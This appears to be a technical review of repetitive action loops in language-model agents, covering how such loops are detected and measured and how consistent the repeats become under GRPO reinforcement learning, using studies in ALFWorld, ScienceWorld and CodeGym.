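# Repetitive Action Loops in Language-Model Agents and Their Consistency During Reinforcement Learning

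## Language-model agents, repeated actions and training on outcomes

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions one at a time and reading the result of each. It may browse a shop, call software tools or move through a simulated house. These agents often repeat actions that gained them nothing. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its behaviour shifts towards whatever earned a reward. Published results disagree on whether this training removes the repetition, though one would expect it to.

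Much of the evidence comes from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text simulation that stands in for a robot in a kitchen or bedroom. Suppose the task is to put a pencil on a desk. The agent goes to drawer 1, finds it closed, opens it and reads, "You open the drawer 1. The drawer 1 is empty." This is a sensible step because it rules out one place the pencil could be. The agent then tries to open drawer 1 again. Because the drawer is already open, the simulator returns "Nothing happens," its stock reply for an action that fails or changes nothing, and the agent tries to open the drawer a third time.

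This example is invented, but the replies follow the simulator's templates, and real runs look much like it. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), which tested several language models in ALFWorld, describes models repeatedly trying to take an object from a place where it was not, until the 50-step limit ended the run.

A trajectory is one run of an agent on a task, from the first observation to success, failure or the step limit. A repeated action is one that the agent takes again in the same trajectory without gaining anything new. An action loop is either several repeated actions in a row or a short sequence of actions that keeps repeating, such as closing an empty drawer and opening it again.

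### The cycle of prompt, action and observation

At each step, the agent's software assembles a prompt, the model writes a reply containing an action, and the environment executes the action and returns an observation, which the software includes in the next prompt. The model stores nothing between steps, so its only information about the drawer is what the prompt contains.

The contents of the prompt therefore matter a good deal, and they differ between designs. The ALFWorld prompts in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contain the task, the number of steps taken so far, the most recent observations with the actions that led to them, the current observation, and a list of admissible actions. The model reasons in text before naming one action. A ScienceWorld prompt in *State2State* (2026) has the same window of recent history. The agent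 in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) instead receives the whole conversation from the beginning of the run.

An agent with a short context window may search a cabinet twice because the first search has dropped out of the prompt. A short window can't explain the repeated attempt to open the drawer, because any window that includes the previous step still contains the failed attempt. Some prompts, such as the ALFWorld instruction in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), even tell the agent that "Nothing happened" means the last action was invalid and that it should try other options. However, the reply doesn't give the reason for the failure. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that ALFWorld returns the same fixed sentence for every action whose preconditions do not hold, so a misnamed object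 and an already open drawer produce the same reply.

A language model does not hold a single next action in store. It assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word), and the software draws from those probabilities until the action is complete. Together the draws give a probability distribution over actions, which researchers call the agent's policy and write as

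$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, \tau_{<t})$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ the current state, $\tau_{<t}$ the history so far and $\theta$ the model's parameters. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest word, and the same prompt gives the same action each time.

In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues trained a small text agent to imitate a rule-based expert. When an action failed, the agent received an uninformative reply and tended to repeat the same wrong action. To counter this, they had the agent generate several alternative commands after a failure and try them in order. Across all task types, in rooms the agent had seen in training, the success rate was 40% with this method and 19% without it.

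Random sampling can also break the loop, but only if some alternative action has a fair chance of being chosen. If the agent reopens drawer 1 with a constant probability of 0.6, it wastes 1.5 steps on average before doing something else. At a probability of 0.95, the average is 19 steps. Liu and colleagues stop their trajectories at 30 steps and *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* stops at 25, so at 0.95 reopening the drawer can use up so many steps that the agent fails the task.

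A stuck agent may well still give some probability to alternative actions, but too little to matter. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (Qiu, Mower and colleagues, 2026) resampled actions at points where an agent was stuck. The samples included plausible alternatives, but the distribution was still concentrated on the action that had just failed. The agents ran on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in parallel, so the finding may not apply to ordinary language models, which write from left to right.

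### When repetition is useful

Repeating an action is often correct. A program that waits for a file to finish downloading has to check more than once, and a web request that timed out may go through on the second try. A repeat is useless when neither the world nor the agent's information could have changed since the last attempt.

Environments differ in how often that condition holds. In ALFWorld's text version, the state changes only through the agent's own actions. An empty drawer stays empty unless the agent puts something into it, so looking again gives the agent no new information, though it may restore a line that has fallen out of its prompt. Some tasks still require repeated actions. One of the six task types asks for two objects in the same place, and an agent that carries them one at a time must go there twice.

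Repeating an action can be useful much more often in ScienceWorld, the other environment that recurs in this literature. It is a text world based on elementary-school science, in which the agent types commands like "use thermometer on beaker". *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) lists 30 task types on 10 topics and more than 200 kinds of household and scientific objects, in places such as a kitchen, a workshop and a greenhouse. According to *ScienceWorld* (2022), which introduced the environment, the world in earlier tools mostly changed only when the agent acted, so the developers wrote a new simulator for processes that run by themselves, such as heating. An agent measuring a melting point, a task mentioned in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), may therefore get a different temperature each time it reads the same thermometer.

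Retrying an action can also make sense when its result is random. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which moves have random results, and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A failed move in Frozen Lake may work on the next try, but the same push from the same position in Sokoban always has the same result.

Repeated text is different from repeated action, though the literature sometimes conflates them. Wang and colleagues describe an "Echo Trap", in which training reduces an agent's varied reasoning to a few stock phrasings. One of their main examples is a bandit game, a choice between options with uncertain payoffs. In their version the agent acts only once per trajectory, so it cannot repeat an action within a trajectory, and the repetition is between responses across many trajectories. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list the Echo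 Trap beside repetitive behaviour as a flaw that survives training. Repeated text and repeated action may share a cause, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other, because an agent can open the same drawer five times and word its justification differently each time.

### Outcome reward and GRPO

In the simplest form of agent training, the reward comes at the end of the task. In the standard formulation, given in *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the agent produces a complete trajectory, an automatic check decides whether it met the goal, and the trajectory receives an outcome reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* notes that ALFWorld gives no reward until the task is done. A step-level reward instead applies to an individual action within the trajectory.

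The main outcome method in this subject is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go, which takes extra memory and computation. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares several attempts at the same task.

Take the pencil task and let the agent attempt it 8 times, the group size that Liu and colleagues used. Five attempts succeed and three fail. The rewards are five ones and three zeros, with a mean of 5/8, or 0.625. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward, so that every success gets 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 and every failure gets 0 − 0.625 = −0.625. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group:

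$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

The standard deviation here is about 0.484, so the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ of trajectory $i$ is roughly +0.77 for a success and −1.29 for a failure. Each failure counts for more than each success because failures are rarer in this group. If the group had only one success, that success would have the largest advantage in absolute value.

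The update then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of tokens in trajectories with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens in those with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing any one token's probability. Wang and colleagues' version for multi-step tasks also divides each trajectory's contribution by its length in tokens, so an action has less weight in a long trajectory than in a short one.

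*DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer, and Wang and colleagues assign it to every token of a trajectory that may contain many actions. Suppose one of the five successful attempts opened drawer 1, opened it again, found the pencil in drawer 3 and put it on the desk. Before division by the standard deviation, the useless second opening receives +0.375, the same as picking up the pencil. In a failed attempt, the reasonable first look into drawer 1 receives −0.625, the same as the mistake that caused the failure. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) notes that over a long task, a reward on the final answer cannot show which steps helped and which caused a failure.

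GRPO does not necessarily encourage the second opening, because the same action also appears in failed attempts, where the update makes it less likely. The net effect depends on the balance over many groups. The hypothesis that GRPO reinforces flawed actions overall because they appear in successful trajectories is called reward miscalibration.

Agents trained this way still waste steps. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) examined a finished GRPO policy in ALFWorld that solved about two thirds of its evaluation episodes within 50 steps, and found that about a third of its steps had no effect. Not all of these were repeated actions, since a first attempt can also have no effect. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* reports a narrower count for an agent trained with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also scores individual steps. About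 half of the actions this agent attempted when their preconditions did not hold were word-for-word repeats of an action that had already failed in the same episode.

### Cold start

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. This is a practical problem for small models. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 0.9% of ScienceWorld tasks before any training. If the model had that success rate on every training task, about 93% of groups of 8 would contain no successes. The share would be higher if tasks varied in difficulty, because the successes would be concentrated in the easier ones.

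Developers therefore usually begin with a cold start, supervised training in which the model learns to imitate example trajectories before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues made five passes over 300 trajectories. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, success on new ALFWorld tasks of familiar types was 28.5% before training, 65.2% after the cold start and 91.7% after GRPO. On ALFWorld task types that the model had not seen in training, GRPO alone reached 48.4%, compared with 85.1% for GRPO after a cold start.

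Imitation also shapes the policy that reinforcement learning starts from. Before the first reward, the model already gives some probability to opening an empty drawer again, and that probability depends partly on the examples it was trained to imitate. GRPO then raises or lowers the probability of actions that the model itself samples.

Success rates rise under this regime, in some cases above 90%. But Liu and colleagues report that, as GRPO training went on, a growing share of repeated actions appeared in at least 5 of 10 samples from the same situation. This is surprising because opening an empty drawer again uses up a step and brings the agent no closer to the pencil, so rewarding success would be expected to discourage it.

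## How repetition is measured within a run and across repeated trials

The threshold of 5 samples in 10 applies to how reliably an agent repeats an action once it has reached a particular situation, not to how many actions it repeats in an ordinary run. For example, one agent might get stuck at drawer 1 in only one run out of a hundred, yet reopen the drawer every time a researcher restarted it from that point. Another might repeat itself at scattered moments in most runs, with only a one-in-five chance at each. The first agent has the higher repetition consistency, even though the second wastes more steps overall.

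Researchers count repetition within a run by applying a rule to the log of actions and observations. To measure consistency, they have to give the model the same prompt again and see what it does.

### Rules for finding a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, compare each step with every earlier step of the same run. They worked mainly in CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves by calling tools. Each step has a signature

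$$x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the tool call, $o_t$ the observation it returned, and $\kappa$ a clean-up step that removes differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. Step $t$ is a looping action if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$. The two observations have to match byte for byte. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the loop rate is the percentage of runs that loop.

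In one example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server from row 3, column 0, and got back the coordinates 3,0. After some useful work elsewhere, it ran the same search twice more and got the same result, because it had never marked that server as visited. A rule that compared only neighbouring steps would have missed the first of these two wasted calls, because the useful work separated it from the original search.

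Including the observation in the signature changes which repeated calls count as loops. When Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, repeated a call in CodeGym, the call returned something new about 30% of the time. A rule based on calls alone would count those repeats as loops.

The same condition can also leave a wasted step uncounted. In the pencil task, the first attempt to open drawer 1 returns a report that the drawer is empty, and the second returns "Nothing happens". Because the observations differ, the signature test does not count the second opening as a looping action, although the agent gained nothing from it. The third opening is the first to match an earlier one.

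OpenHands, an open platform for software-writing agents, has a stricter rule. According to Chen and colleagues, it treats an agent as stuck once an action has produced the same result four times in a row. That threshold may suit monitoring live runs, where an agent can reasonably repeat the same check two or three times.

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) define an action loop as any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in the same trial. Their task is a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving joints that block one another in a pattern the agent has to discover. Repeated sequences often overlap. If an agent moves joints A, B, C, D, A, B, C, D, then ABC, BCD and ABCD all appear twice, and counting all three would count the same moves several times. Zenkri and Brock therefore use integer programming, a method for finding the best combination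 of yes-or-no choices, to select the non-overlapping loops that together cover as many of the trial's actions as possible. In this example, it selects ABCD, which covers all eight moves, while ABC covers only six.

This rule does not account for what each action achieved. The same three moves can have a different result once another joint has shifted, so some of the sequences it counts may be sensible second attempts.

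The table applies the three rules to two invented runs. In one, the agent keeps opening drawer 1, and in the other it alternates between opening and closing it. For the sequence rule, we assume that the two appearances of a sequence may not overlap.

| Rule | Keeps opening the drawer | Opens and closes it in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Same call and observation as any earlier step | Loop at the 3rd action | Loop at the 3rd action |
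| Same call and observation four times in a row | Loop at the 5th action | Never a loop |
| Sequence of three or more actions appearing twice | Loop at the 6th action | Loop at the 7th action |

A loop rate also doesn't measure how severe the loops are, because a run with one wasted call counts the same as a run with twenty. Measures of severity divide the number of repeated actions by a total, and the result depends on whether that total is the steps taken or the step limit. If a run succeeds after 10 steps and 2 of them were retries, retries make up 20% of the steps taken but less than 7% of a 30-step limit. In Chen and colleagues' data, looping runs of Qwen3-8B contained 6.5 looping actions on average. The limit was 30 turns, so if each turn had one call, looping actions took up about 22% of the limit. Across all runs, including those with no loop, looping actions made up 24.9% of the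 steps taken.

Loop rates from different environments are not directly comparable, because outside CodeGym, Chen and colleagues used each environment's own detector. The untrained Qwen3-8B looped in 55.2% of ALFWorld runs and 96.5% of ScienceWorld runs, but differences between the detectors may explain some of that gap.

### Loops and failed runs

In all six models that Chen and colleagues compared, runs that contained loops failed more often than loop-free runs, with average failure rates of 59.5% and 33.4%. For Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, 85% of looping runs failed, compared with 68% of loop-free runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the figures were 48% and 12%. In all of these runs, the software replaced older history with a summary once the prompt grew too long, and this replacement makes loops more common.

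Zenkri and Brock report a similar relation for GPT-4o, an older model, in a simulated lockbox. Over 210 trials, they varied how often the agent received a false report of what its last action had done. Sets of trials in which loops were more common tended to have lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.69. This correlation is between rates for sets of trials, not between looping and failing in individual trials.

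Loops could cause failure by using up the step budget, but unsuccessful runs also have more chances to loop because they usually continue past the point where a successful run would have ended. Hard tasks make runs longer too. In Chen and colleagues' CodeGym runs, looping actions made up 4.1% of the first five steps and 42.8% of steps 16 to 20, counting only the runs that got that far. Some of the excess failures among looping runs would therefore occur even if the loops did no harm.

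Chen and colleagues also tried looser definitions of repetition on runs where Qwen3-8B had access to its whole history. For each definition, they calculated an odds ratio by dividing the odds of failure in runs with that kind of repetition by the odds in runs without it. A ratio above 1 means that failure was more common in runs with the repetition.

| Pattern | Share of runs | Odds ratio of failure |
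|---|---|---|
| Same call, same observation (the loop rule) | 28.6% | 1.62 |
| Same call, new observation | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Arguments alternating A, B, A within three calls | 3.3% | 3.10 |
| Same tool, different arguments, with the same observation or only a small edit | 75.7% | 0.68 |
| Different call, observation already in the prompt | 52.3% | 0.69 |

Repeated calls that returned new information had a higher odds ratio for failure (2.00) than true loops (1.62), although the difference may be noise. Calls that returned something already in the prompt were more common in successful runs. Neither result is what we would expect if wasted calls caused the failures. The table fits the view that several kinds of repetition are signs of a long or difficult run.

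A more direct test is to stop the loops and see whether success improves. Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refuses any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. Counting only the calls that ran, the share of runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate barely changed, at 25.3% with the blocker and 25.1% without it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The agent still proposed repeat calls in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before. The blocker stopped those calls from running, but the agent still used a turn writing out each one. The blocker also stopped repeats that would have returned something new, which may have prevented some successes. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the models to avoid loops, the success rate stayed about the same for Qwen3-8B and rose by about 7 percentage points for two larger Qwen models,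 though training can also change other behavior.

In Zenkri and Brock's experiment, GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials when every report was true and about 66% when 40% of reports were false, the noise level at which loops were least common. But the false reports also gave the agent wrong information about the joints, which could have affected success independently of looping. Zenkri and Brock therefore present loops as a candidate explanation for the difference.

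### Resampling the same situation

Liu and colleagues measured repetition consistency using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They let each checkpoint generate trajectories in the environment and picked out the repeated actions. To test how confidently the agent chose each of these actions, they gave it ten trials and counted the repeats. They call a repetition highly consistent if it occurs in 5 of the 10 trials, and they track the percentage of repeated actions that reach this level.

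Liu and colleagues do not say whether 5 means exactly 5 or at least 5. "At least 5" is more plausible, because under "exactly 5" an action that the agent repeated in all ten trials would not count as highly consistent. They also do not give the number of trajectories, the temperature or their rule for recognising a repeated action.

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a probability. If the agent repeats the action with true probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing at least 5 repeats is

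$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

which gives the following values.

| True repeat probability | Chance of at least 5 in 10 | Chance of exactly 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 0.1% |

With a threshold of "at least 5", about one in seven actions with a true probability of 0.3 would be classed as highly consistent, and more than a third of those at 0.5 would not. These errors affect every checkpoint alike, so they wouldn't create a trend over training by themselves, but they make each measurement less certain. If a checkpoint produced 50 repeated actions and the expected share above the threshold was 30%, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, so a change of that size between two checkpoints could easily be chance.

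An alternative is to report the average repeat rate. Chen and colleagues took 150 points at which Qwen3-8B had looped, rebuilt the prompt at each one and sampled 16 continuations at a temperature of 0.7. The agent chose the looping action again in 15.3% of the samples. This average does not show how the repeats are distributed across the points. If every point had a repeat probability of about 0.15, only about 1% of points would pass a test requiring at least 5 repeats in 10 samples. If the agent always repeated itself at 15% of the points and never at the others, 15% would pass.

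Researchers can also read action probabilities from the model without sampling actions. Qiu and colleagues did this at 208 failed steps in ALFWorld, comparing the probability of the action that had just failed with that of an action that served the goal. One of their diffusion models gave the failed action the higher probability even when they replaced the goal in the prompt. Chen and colleagues compared, at 250 points, the probability of the looping action with that of the action that later broke the loop. Qwen3-8B gave the loop-breaking action the higher probability at 49.6% of these points.

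Direct scoring avoids the noise of a small sample, but it covers only the actions that the researcher thought to compare. It is also hard to apply to agents that write out their reasoning before acting, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same action. Resampling the whole reply accounts for these different chains.

Consistency also depends on temperature. At temperature zero, the agent should repeat the action in either all ten trials or none, unless small numerical differences between computations change its output. The loop rate can still take any value. Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of CodeGym runs at temperature zero and in 63.3% at 0.7, so choosing words more randomly did not stop it from looping.

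### Testing only the repeats that occurred

Liu and colleagues' protocol starts from repeats that the agent made, so a situation in which the agent repeats itself with probability 0.8 is four times as likely to enter the test as one in which it does so with probability 0.2. If training changes the mix of situations tested, the measured consistency changes too, even if the agent becomes no more consistent in any situation.

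Suppose an agent meets 110 situations in which it could repeat an action. The probability of repeating is 0.2 in 100 of them and 0.8 in the other 10, so the expected number of repeats is 20 + 8 = 28, of which 29% come from the high-probability situations. Training then lowers the probability in the 100 milder situations to 0.05 and doesn't change it in the other 10. The expected number of repeats falls to 5 + 8 = 13, but the share from the high-probability situations rises to 62%.

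A test requiring at least 5 repeats in 10 trials would show the same pattern. The share of observed repeats that passed would rise from about 31% to about 61%, even though no situation became more likely to produce a repeat and most became less likely. If the researcher had instead tested all 110 situations each time, the share that passed would have fallen from 12% to 9%.

An agent that really was becoming more consistent could produce the same rise, so this example does not show that Liu and colleagues' result is an artefact. Telling the two cases apart would require either the number of repeats per trajectory at each checkpoint or a fixed set of situations on which to test every checkpoint. The drawback of a fixed set is that a trained agent may no longer reach the situations in which an earlier version got stuck.

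Chen and colleagues' data give some idea of how much the measured repetition rate depends on which situations are sampled. At points where Qwen3-8B had looped, it repeated the looping action in 15.3% of samples. At 300 other points, which they chose without checking for a loop at that step, it repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples. The choice of points cannot explain the whole gap, because the looping action was not always the latest call and so the two rates do not always count the same kind of repetition.

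The rule for identifying repeats can distort the measure in a similar way. Chen and colleagues also sampled at 80 points where an earlier identical call had returned a different observation, so trying again was reasonable. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 51.7% of samples, compared with 16.5% at a matching set of looping points, where repeating it was useless. A study that identified repeats by the action alone could therefore fill its high-consistency group with good decisions. This risk is smaller in ALFWorld, where few repeats are useful.

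### Consistency over whole runs

Other studies measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time it attempts a task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office-style tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model attempted each task 10 times at a temperature of 1. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the model.

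Yagubyan's main measure compares the order of the tools in two runs:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer run}}$$

The edit distance is the number of tool names one has to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other. A run that searches, looks up a contact and sends an email differs by one removal from a run that searches and sends, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Yagubyan averages this similarity over all 45 pairs of runs. A second measure compares arguments, such as names and dates. It divides the number of argument values that two calls share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for arguments, so agents called tools in much the same order each time but varied more in the arguments they used.

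In these tasks, 90.2% of runs were correct when the similarity in tool order was 0.90 or higher, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Variation in the arguments had no clear relation to correctness.

These scores cannot detect loops because they compare runs with each other and do not measure repetition within a run. An agent that opens drawer 1 five times in every run gets a perfect score for tool order, and so does an agent that opens five different drawers in every run, because the measure ignores which drawer the agent opened.

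A measure closer to repetition consistency comes from Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, who start pairs of runs from the same point in an interaction. At each later step they compare the two actions with a language-inference model, which judges whether two statements agree or conflict. The pair scores 0 if the actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The divergence from a starting point $s$ is the expected sum of these scores, with later steps counting for less:

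$$U(s,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, d(a_t, a'_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the actions of the two runs at step $t$, $d$ is the score and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a contradiction at the starting point adds 1 to the sum and one three steps later adds 0.73. In practice, a small neural network estimates the sum without requiring both runs to finish.

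Liu and colleagues resampled only the next action, while this measure also covers what follows it. If an agent reopens the drawer in half of the samples and leaves in the other half, the two kinds of run may differ for many steps, and the divergence will then be large. If the agent keeps reopening the drawer until the limit in every sample, the divergence is zero, the best possible score. Abichandani and colleagues accept this and treat consistency as independent of correctness, since an agent can fail in the same way every time.

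The pass^k metric, which they regard as the closest existing measure of agent consistency, is the probability that all $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The metric doesn't take into account what the agent does during an attempt, so an agent that always gets stuck at drawer 1 and an agent that fails in a different way each time both score zero.

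## What happens to repetition during reinforcement learning

Few studies track repetition during training, and those that do report opposite trends. Liu and colleagues found that agents repeated some actions more consistently as GRPO went on. Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, found that repeated actions became a smaller share of their agents' actions. Both findings could be right, because Liu and colleagues tested how reliably an agent repeats itself at a given point in a run, while Qiao and colleagues counted repeats over whole runs.

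### Repeats that become more consistent

Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. During training, the agents' repeated actions did not become less consistent, and the share of these actions that recurred in 5 of 10 samples grew.

That share can grow even if the average stays the same. Suppose ten repeated actions each recur in 4 of 10 samples early in training. Later, six of them recur in only 1 sample, two in 8 and two in 9. The average is still 4, but the share that recurs in at least 5 samples has risen from 0% to 40%. In this example, training has made six of the repeats rare and the other four more common.

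Liu and colleagues found a similar split when they followed individual bad actions, which they identified using five judgments from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model. Some faded during training, while others became more firmly established. This supports the repetition curve only indirectly, because the labels are a language model's opinion and a bad action need not be a repeated one. The high-consistency share could also have risen because milder repeats disappeared from the test.

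Liu and colleagues also cite *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) for the observation that agents repeat themselves more after GRPO. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues argue that training on final success alone often reinforces flawed or inefficient reasoning. Their method adds rewards for steps such as planning and reflection, and they report significant reductions in redundant actions. Outperforming another training method doesn't show whether repetition rose or fell under outcome reward. If outcome training removed a third of an agent's redundant actions and the new method removed two thirds, the new method would still leave fewer of them.

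In January 2026, Liu and colleagues revised and retitled their paper. The first version was about why flawed actions survive GRPO, while the revised version is about why trained agents do badly on tasks unlike those they trained on. Both versions propose the same cause, gradient coupling, in which reinforcing a good action also raises the probability of a bad action in a similar situation. The repetition curve, which is the most direct evidence for rising consistency, is not in the revised version's main sections or appendix. Its omission is not a retraction, since the curve is less relevant to a paper about generalization.

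One passage in the revised paper fits poorly with that evidence. Liu and colleagues write that several training methods score about the same on familiar tasks because a cold start eliminates most bad behaviour and reinforcement learning weakens it further. They expect more trouble on unfamiliar types of task, where training cannot punish the agent's bad actions directly. After GRPO, their smaller model solved 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks of familiar types and 69.7% of tasks of new types. If repetition follows the same pattern, it could fade on familiar tasks and persist on new ones.

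### Repeats as a share of all actions

Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each for 40 warmup steps and then 60 steps of GRPO. The reward was 1 or 0 in ALFWorld and included credit for partial progress in ScienceWorld.

Qiao and colleagues compared four kinds of warmup. Some models imitated trajectories from a larger teacher model, Qwen3-32B, and others imitated only the teacher's successful trajectories. A third group used GRPO from the start, with no teacher. The fourth group generated their own trajectories while the teacher supplied the token it would have generated at each point, a procedure they call on-policy warmup.

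An action counted as a repeat if the same text, ignoring capitalization and spacing, had appeared earlier in the trajectory, regardless of the observation. The rule therefore counted the second attempt to open drawer 1, but also a necessary return to the desk with a second pencil.

The table gives repeated actions as a percentage of all actions, before and after the 60 steps of GRPO. The ALFWorld figures are for familiar tasks, and the ScienceWorld figures are for a separate set of test tasks.

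| Warmup | ALFWorld, 1.7B | ALFWorld, 4B | ScienceWorld, 1.7B | ScienceWorld, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the teacher | 60.1 → 24.2 | 29.3 → 19.7 | 88.3 → 46.9 | 62.6 → 35.6 |
| Imitation of the teacher's successes | 61.7 → 32.2 | 29.7 → 13.6 | 86.6 → 59.0 | 59.1 → 28.8 |
| GRPO | 38.5 → 27.9 | 22.7 → 17.6 | 77.1 → 53.1 | 38.5 → 36.4 |
| On-policy warmup | 18.5 → 20.1 | 16.4 → 12.9 | 44.8 → 36.8 | 36.6 → 33.0 |

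The share fell in 15 of these 16 comparisons. It also fell in all eight comparisons on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, by 1.4 to 39.2 percentage points. These eight comparisons are not independent evidence, because they test the same trained models on different tasks.

Repetition fell most where it was initially most common. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the four starting values were up to 43 points apart, but the final values were within about 12 points of each other.

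Some of the smaller changes may be noise. The one increase was 1.6 points, measured on 140 tasks. If the share of repeats varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of each average would be about 1.7 points, so the increase could easily be chance. So could the fall of 1.4 points, which was measured on only 64 tasks. A drop of 36 points is far too large to be chance.

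### Fewer failures or less repetition in each failure

Part of the fall in repetition may come from agents succeeding more often. Failed runs contain more repeats than successful ones, so as fewer runs fail, the overall share of repeats falls even if the agent is just as repetitive in the runs it still fails.

For example, suppose a successful run takes 12 steps, including 1 repeat, and a failed run takes 30 steps, including 18 repeats. Repeats then make up 52% of all actions at a success rate of 30% but only 25% at a success rate of 84%, even though failed runs are as repetitive as before. The success rate of Qiao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter ALFWorld agent rose by about this much, from 29.6% to 84.0%, after it had imitated the teacher.

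The fall in repetition would still be real, because the trained agent does waste fewer steps. It may also succeed more often because it gets stuck less. But the share of repetition can fall across all runs even if the runs that still fail remain highly repetitive.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two agents repeated actions in their failed runs. The repeated-action rate was 63.4% for an agent trained with GRPO on task success alone and 24.9% for an agent whose training alternated between task success and a reward for exploring. The rate of recovery from errors was 0.0% for the first agent and 20.1% for the second.

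The comparison has no figures for an untrained agent, so it can't show that GRPO increased repetition in failed runs. Selection also affects the comparison, because an agent that gets better at easy tasks will fail mainly on hard ones. In ALFWorld, Ye and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B agent succeeded on 54.4% of tasks before training and 94.4% after GRPO training that rewarded task success. The few failures that remain after such an improvement are unlikely to resemble those of the untrained model.

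### Tests on the same situations

Testing every version of an agent in the same situations avoids this change in the mix of runs. Qiao and colleagues did this for valid actions, those the simulator currently permits. They took 447 points from ALFWorld runs and sampled four actions at each point from successive versions of their 4-billion-parameter agents.

Over 40 steps of GRPO, the share of valid actions at these points changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 percentage points, depending on the warmup. In whole runs on familiar tasks, it changed by between −0.5 and +7.5 points over 60 steps. This suggests that some agents improved partly by avoiding situations where they tended to make mistakes. The two tests also covered different tasks and training lengths, so the gap between their results is not a precise measure of that effect. The first test also does not show how often the sampled actions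 repeated earlier ones.

Qiao and colleagues also tested 311 points within actions where the untrained model gave one token a probability of at least 0.9 but the teacher preferred a different token. At each point, they forced one token or the other and let the untrained model complete the run. The teacher's token raised the share of valid actions from 67.4% to 82.2% and the success rate from 26.5% to 29.7%, so some of the model's confident choices were mistakes.

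The average probability of the teacher's alternatives rose over 40 steps of GRPO in all four agents, although the teacher was no longer involved. It went from 3.8% to 10.0% in the agent that had imitated all the teacher's trajectories, and from 12.5% to 20.8% in the agent trained with GRPO from the start. If GRPO generally made repetitive mistakes more consistent, these probabilities should have fallen.

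This is evidence against confident mistakes generally becoming more fixed, but not against Liu and colleagues' narrower finding, because an average can rise while some individual choices become more fixed. The 311 points were also not selected for repetition, so they may include few cases like the empty drawer.

### Persisting in an error

Two agents can make errors equally often, yet one may repeat them much less. Qiao and colleagues measured a 4-billion-parameter model after imitation and after on-policy warmup, in both cases before the final 60 steps of GRPO. About half of the runs on familiar ALFWorld tasks contained an invalid action in each case. But identical invalid actions taken in a row made up 3.93% of all actions after imitation and 0.66% after on-policy warmup.

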